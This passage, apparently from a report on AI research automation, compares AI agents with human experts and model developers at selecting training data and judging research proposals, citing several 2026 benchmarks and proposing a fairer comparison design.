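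Comparing agents with the teams that develop models is harder still, because the teams have much larger budgets. In Wang's study, none of the three agents raised the mathematics score of one base model, Olmo 3 7B, with the version that looked best overall. The Allen Institute for AI used millions of fine-tuning examples to turn the same base model into a strong reasoner. PostTrainBench, a benchmark that Rank and colleagues introduced in 2026, is closer to a developer's job. It gives an agent a base model, a target test, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours, and leaves the training method open. According to He and colleagues, agents in the audited runs settled on supervised fine-tuning and spent most of their remaining effort revising the data. Data selection was therefore central even when the agents could have worked on something else.

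Two 2026 tests of research judgement gave different results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each of eight AI research tasks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals, and the best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. A plausible explanation is that models do better when an experiment soon shows whether a choice was right. Experiments can soon show whether training data for mathematics was well chosen, but choosing data for qualities that are hard to score is closer to judging proposals.

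In all the agent studies, people also supplied the tests, the training budget and the rules. Wang's agents could search for their own data, but people had chosen the five subjects and decided how to weigh a gain in medicine against a loss in mathematics.

A fair comparison would give experts and agents the same pool of examples, the same student model and the same number of training runs, then score both on questions that neither had seen. The comparison would need to be repeated, because the gaps are likely to be only a point or two. It should also record the hours and computing time each side used, since if the scores tied, the better choice would be whichever cost less.
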